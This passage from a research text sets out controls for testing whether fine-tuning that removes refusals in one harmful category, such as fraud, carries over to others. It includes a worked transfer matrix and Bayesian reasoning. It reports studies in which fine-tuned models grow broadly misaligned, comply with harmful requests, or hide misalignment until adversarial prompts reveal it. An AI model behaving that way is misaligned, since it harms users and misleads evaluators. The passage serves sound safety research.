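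In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), researchers switched off a set of attention heads, then restored their normal activity either while the model read the prompt or while it produced the answer. The share of the damage repaired shows at which stage the heads matter, but not what information they carry. To test that, the researchers copied activations between prompts that looked alike but required different computations. They count a small change in an answer's probability as evidence that the heads affect the model. They count it as evidence that the heads transfer the computation only if the ranking of the answers also changes.

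### Controls and the mistakes they catch

The predictions hold only if the measured change comes from what the researcher trained. These controls test that assumption:

| Control | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Counting a general effect of fine-tuning as transfer |
| The same prompts with harmless answers | Blaming harmful answers for an effect of the prompts or format |
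| A model that never had the behaviour | Counting newly learned content as recovered content |
| Several training strengths | Missing transfer after weak training, or differences after strong training |
| Both directions of transfer | Inferring full sharing or full separation from one direction |
| Varied formats | Taking shared wording for a shared mechanism |
| Repeated random seeds | Taking chance differences between runs for structure |
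| Tests of general ability | Taking damage to the model for a change in its behaviour |

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can weaken safety considerably. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two small models on school maths alone substantially reduced their safety, though less than harmful data did. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two general instruction sets with the safety questions removed. Harmful compliance rose substantially in all four cases, but it rose far less when they trained the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions. The control answers should therefore come from the same source as the harmful ones. If GPT-4o wrote the fraud answers and the model itself wrote the control answers, subtracting the control would not fully remove the effect of learning from another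 writer.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect advice in each of several domains, with three seeds. The correct advice served as a harmless control, and only the incorrect advice caused broad misalignment. In the EMERGE benchmark, the control models faced the same leading test questions as the others, so their near-zero average shift shows that the questions alone didn't produce the misbehaviour. A control for refusal is harder to design, because the harmless answer to a fraud request is usually a refusal. A control trained on refusals would refuse more than the original model, which would exaggerate the difference between the two fine-tunes. Helpful answers to harmless questions about fraud, such as how banks detect it, would make a more neutral control.

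A control model that never had the behaviour is most useful for facts. For example, Deeb and Roger measured 31.2% accuracy on birthdays the model had never learned. This control is less useful for refusal, because fine-tuning cannot reduce refusals in a model that never refused.

The amount of training can reverse the conclusion. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with the same model trained on secure code. They saved copies during training to see when the two began to differ. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40 and was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart, but it was clearly misaligned by the end. A researcher who stopped training at step 8 would have reported no transfer. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the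 latest copy without a significant difference, so smaller differences may have been present earlier.

A researcher looking for hidden knowledge also has to try enough fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger used six learning rates and six passes through the data, and kept the best result. With a wider search, they recovered knowledge from a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. The control model needs the same search, because the best of many runs will score higher than a typical run by chance alone.

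Testing both directions has a long history in psychology, where researchers look for a double dissociation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a proof by Schmidt and Biafora of what this pattern rules out. Applied to refusal, let $C$ and $D$ be the refusal rates for fraud and hate speech, and suppose that both depend on a single process $p$:

$$C=f(p),\qquad D=g(p),$$

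where neither $f$ nor $g$ ever falls as $p$ rises. Suppose the fraud-trained model refuses less fraud but more hate speech than the hate-trained model. The fraud rates then require $p$ to be lower in the fraud-trained model, and the hate speech rates require it to be higher. No single process can do both. The proof works equally well for percentages and log-odds, since it needs only the order of the rates.

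A double dissociation between two fine-tunes doesn't show that the original model had two mechanisms. In the additive model, where refusal is $a+b_i$, let all the refusal come from the shared weight, so that $a=4$ and every $b_i=0$. Training on fraud lowers refusal to 0 for fraud and 2 for hate speech, and training on hate speech reverses these values. The result is a double dissociation, even though setting $a$ to zero in the original model would have ended refusal in both categories. The fine-tuning created the difference by changing the separate weights. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes a related point about brains, citing work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without separate modules.

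Varying the training format helps rule out transfer that comes from more superficial similarities. Li and colleagues weakened emergent misalignment by changing only the form of the training prompts, and Yoon and colleagues recovered forgotten names with questions that shared only their wording. If transfer from fraud to malware disappears when the fraud answers no longer begin with "Sure, here is", the transfer probably came from a shared opening phrase. The researcher should vary the test format too, because a model may show the change only on prompts that resemble its training data.

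Differences between seeds are often as large as the effects researchers want to interpret. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, the small Llama model's harmful compliance after four passes through one instruction set ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Of the 12 open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, two became significantly more misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. EMERGE has a single seed per fine-tune. Domingues and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.213 to 0.225 for the average shift in Gemma-3-12B, but it accounts only for the choice of test questions, so a second training run could easily fall outside it.

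General ability needs more than one measure. EMERGE scores misbehaviour only in coherent answers, and the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, so the remaining answers could have been an unusual subset. Domingues and colleagues checked this by recomputing the shifts on questions to which both the original and the fine-tuned model gave scorable answers, and the ranking of the results did not change.

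Ability tests can also measure the behaviour under study. Training on incorrect legal answers lowered scores on a science knowledge test by an average of 10.6 points. The models may have lost some knowledge, or they may have learned to give wrong answers in other fields too, which would be transfer.

### A worked matrix

An invented example shows how much one control can matter. A model refuses 90% of requests in each of three categories. A researcher fine-tunes one copy on each category and another on school maths, with these refusal rates in per cent:

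| Training data | Fraud | Malware | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| School maths | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Fraud | 10 | 30 | 48 |
| Malware | 30 | 10 | 46 |
| Hate speech | 58 | 56 | 10 |

As before, $b_j$ is the original refusal rate for category $j$, and $b_{j|i}$ the rate after training on category $i$. Dividing the fall in the held-out category by the fall in the trained one gives the normalised transfer

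$$T_{i\to j}=\frac{b_j-b_{j|i}}{b_i-b_{i|i}}.$$

From fraud to hate speech, this is $(90-48)/(90-10)=0.53$. To subtract the effect of unrelated training, the researcher replaces each original rate with the rate $c_j$ after school maths:

$$T'_{i\to j}=\frac{c_j-b_{j|i}}{c_i-b_{i|i}}.$$

The same cell becomes $(50-48)/(60-10)=0.04$. The table gives every cell before and after the subtraction:

| Trained on | Fraud | Malware | Hate speech |
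|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.04 |
| Malware | 0.75 → 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 → 0.08 |
| Hate speech | 0.40 → 0.05 | 0.43 → 0.10 | 1 |

Before the researcher subtracts the effect of fine-tuning on school maths, fine-tuning on any category strongly affects every other, and the researcher would probably report one mechanism. After the subtraction, fraud and malware still affect each other, but they have almost no effect on hate speech, and it has almost none on them. The pattern is the same in log-odds, where the effect is 0.48 between fraud and malware and at most 0.08 between the other pairs.

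The small values are too imprecise to rank. If the hate speech rate after fraud training varied between seeds by 9 points, as in the widest case that Fraser and colleagues report, the 0.04 could be anything from −0.05 to 0.13, even if every other rate were exact.

The subtraction also doesn't prove that hate speech has its own mechanism. Fine-tuning on school maths lowered refusals in all three categories, possibly by weakening an inhibitor they share. Subtracting the maths effect would then remove the evidence for that inhibitor. The adjusted matrix shows which transfer depends on the content of the harmful data. The researcher would have to look inside the model to find out why maths affects refusal.

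### How far one result should move a belief

Because several structures can produce the same result, a transfer test changes the odds between them without settling the question. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{one}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{many}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{one})}{P(\text{many})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{one})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{many})}.$$

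Suppose strong transfer has a probability of 0.9 if there is one mechanism and 0.6 if there are many. Observing strong transfer multiplies the odds for one mechanism by $0.9/0.6=1.5$, and not observing it multiplies the odds for many mechanisms by $0.4/0.1=4$. A researcher who starts at even odds would give one mechanism a 60% chance in the first case and a 20% chance in the second.

Both probabilities are assumed, and no experiment has measured them. The 0.6 is high because overrides, shared wording and general effects of fine-tuning can cause transfer between separate mechanisms. The 0.9 is below 1 because weak training, or training only some layers, can hide a shared mechanism.

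If good controls excluded most of the other causes of transfer and reduced the 0.6 to 0.2, strong transfer would multiply the odds for one mechanism by 4.5 instead of 1.5.

A change hidden behind a trigger has the opposite effect, because it makes the absence of transfer less informative. Suppose that a third of all strong transfer doesn't show on standard prompts, whatever the structure. The probability of seeing transfer then falls to 0.6 if there is one mechanism and 0.4 if there are many. Seeing transfer still multiplies the odds for one mechanism by 1.5, but not seeing it now multiplies the odds for many by only $0.6/0.4=1.5$, down from 4. Schreiber and Goldstein found such a case when they stopped training Qwen3-235B early enough that it looked no more misaligned than its secure-code control. Under adversarial prompts, it still behaved much like the fully trained model.

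The researcher also can't apply the factor of 1.5 separately to each cell of a matrix, which would multiply the odds by about 11 if six held-out cells showed strong transfer. If one general tendency to comply had caused the transfer, it would probably appear in all six cells, so together they may provide little more evidence than one cell.
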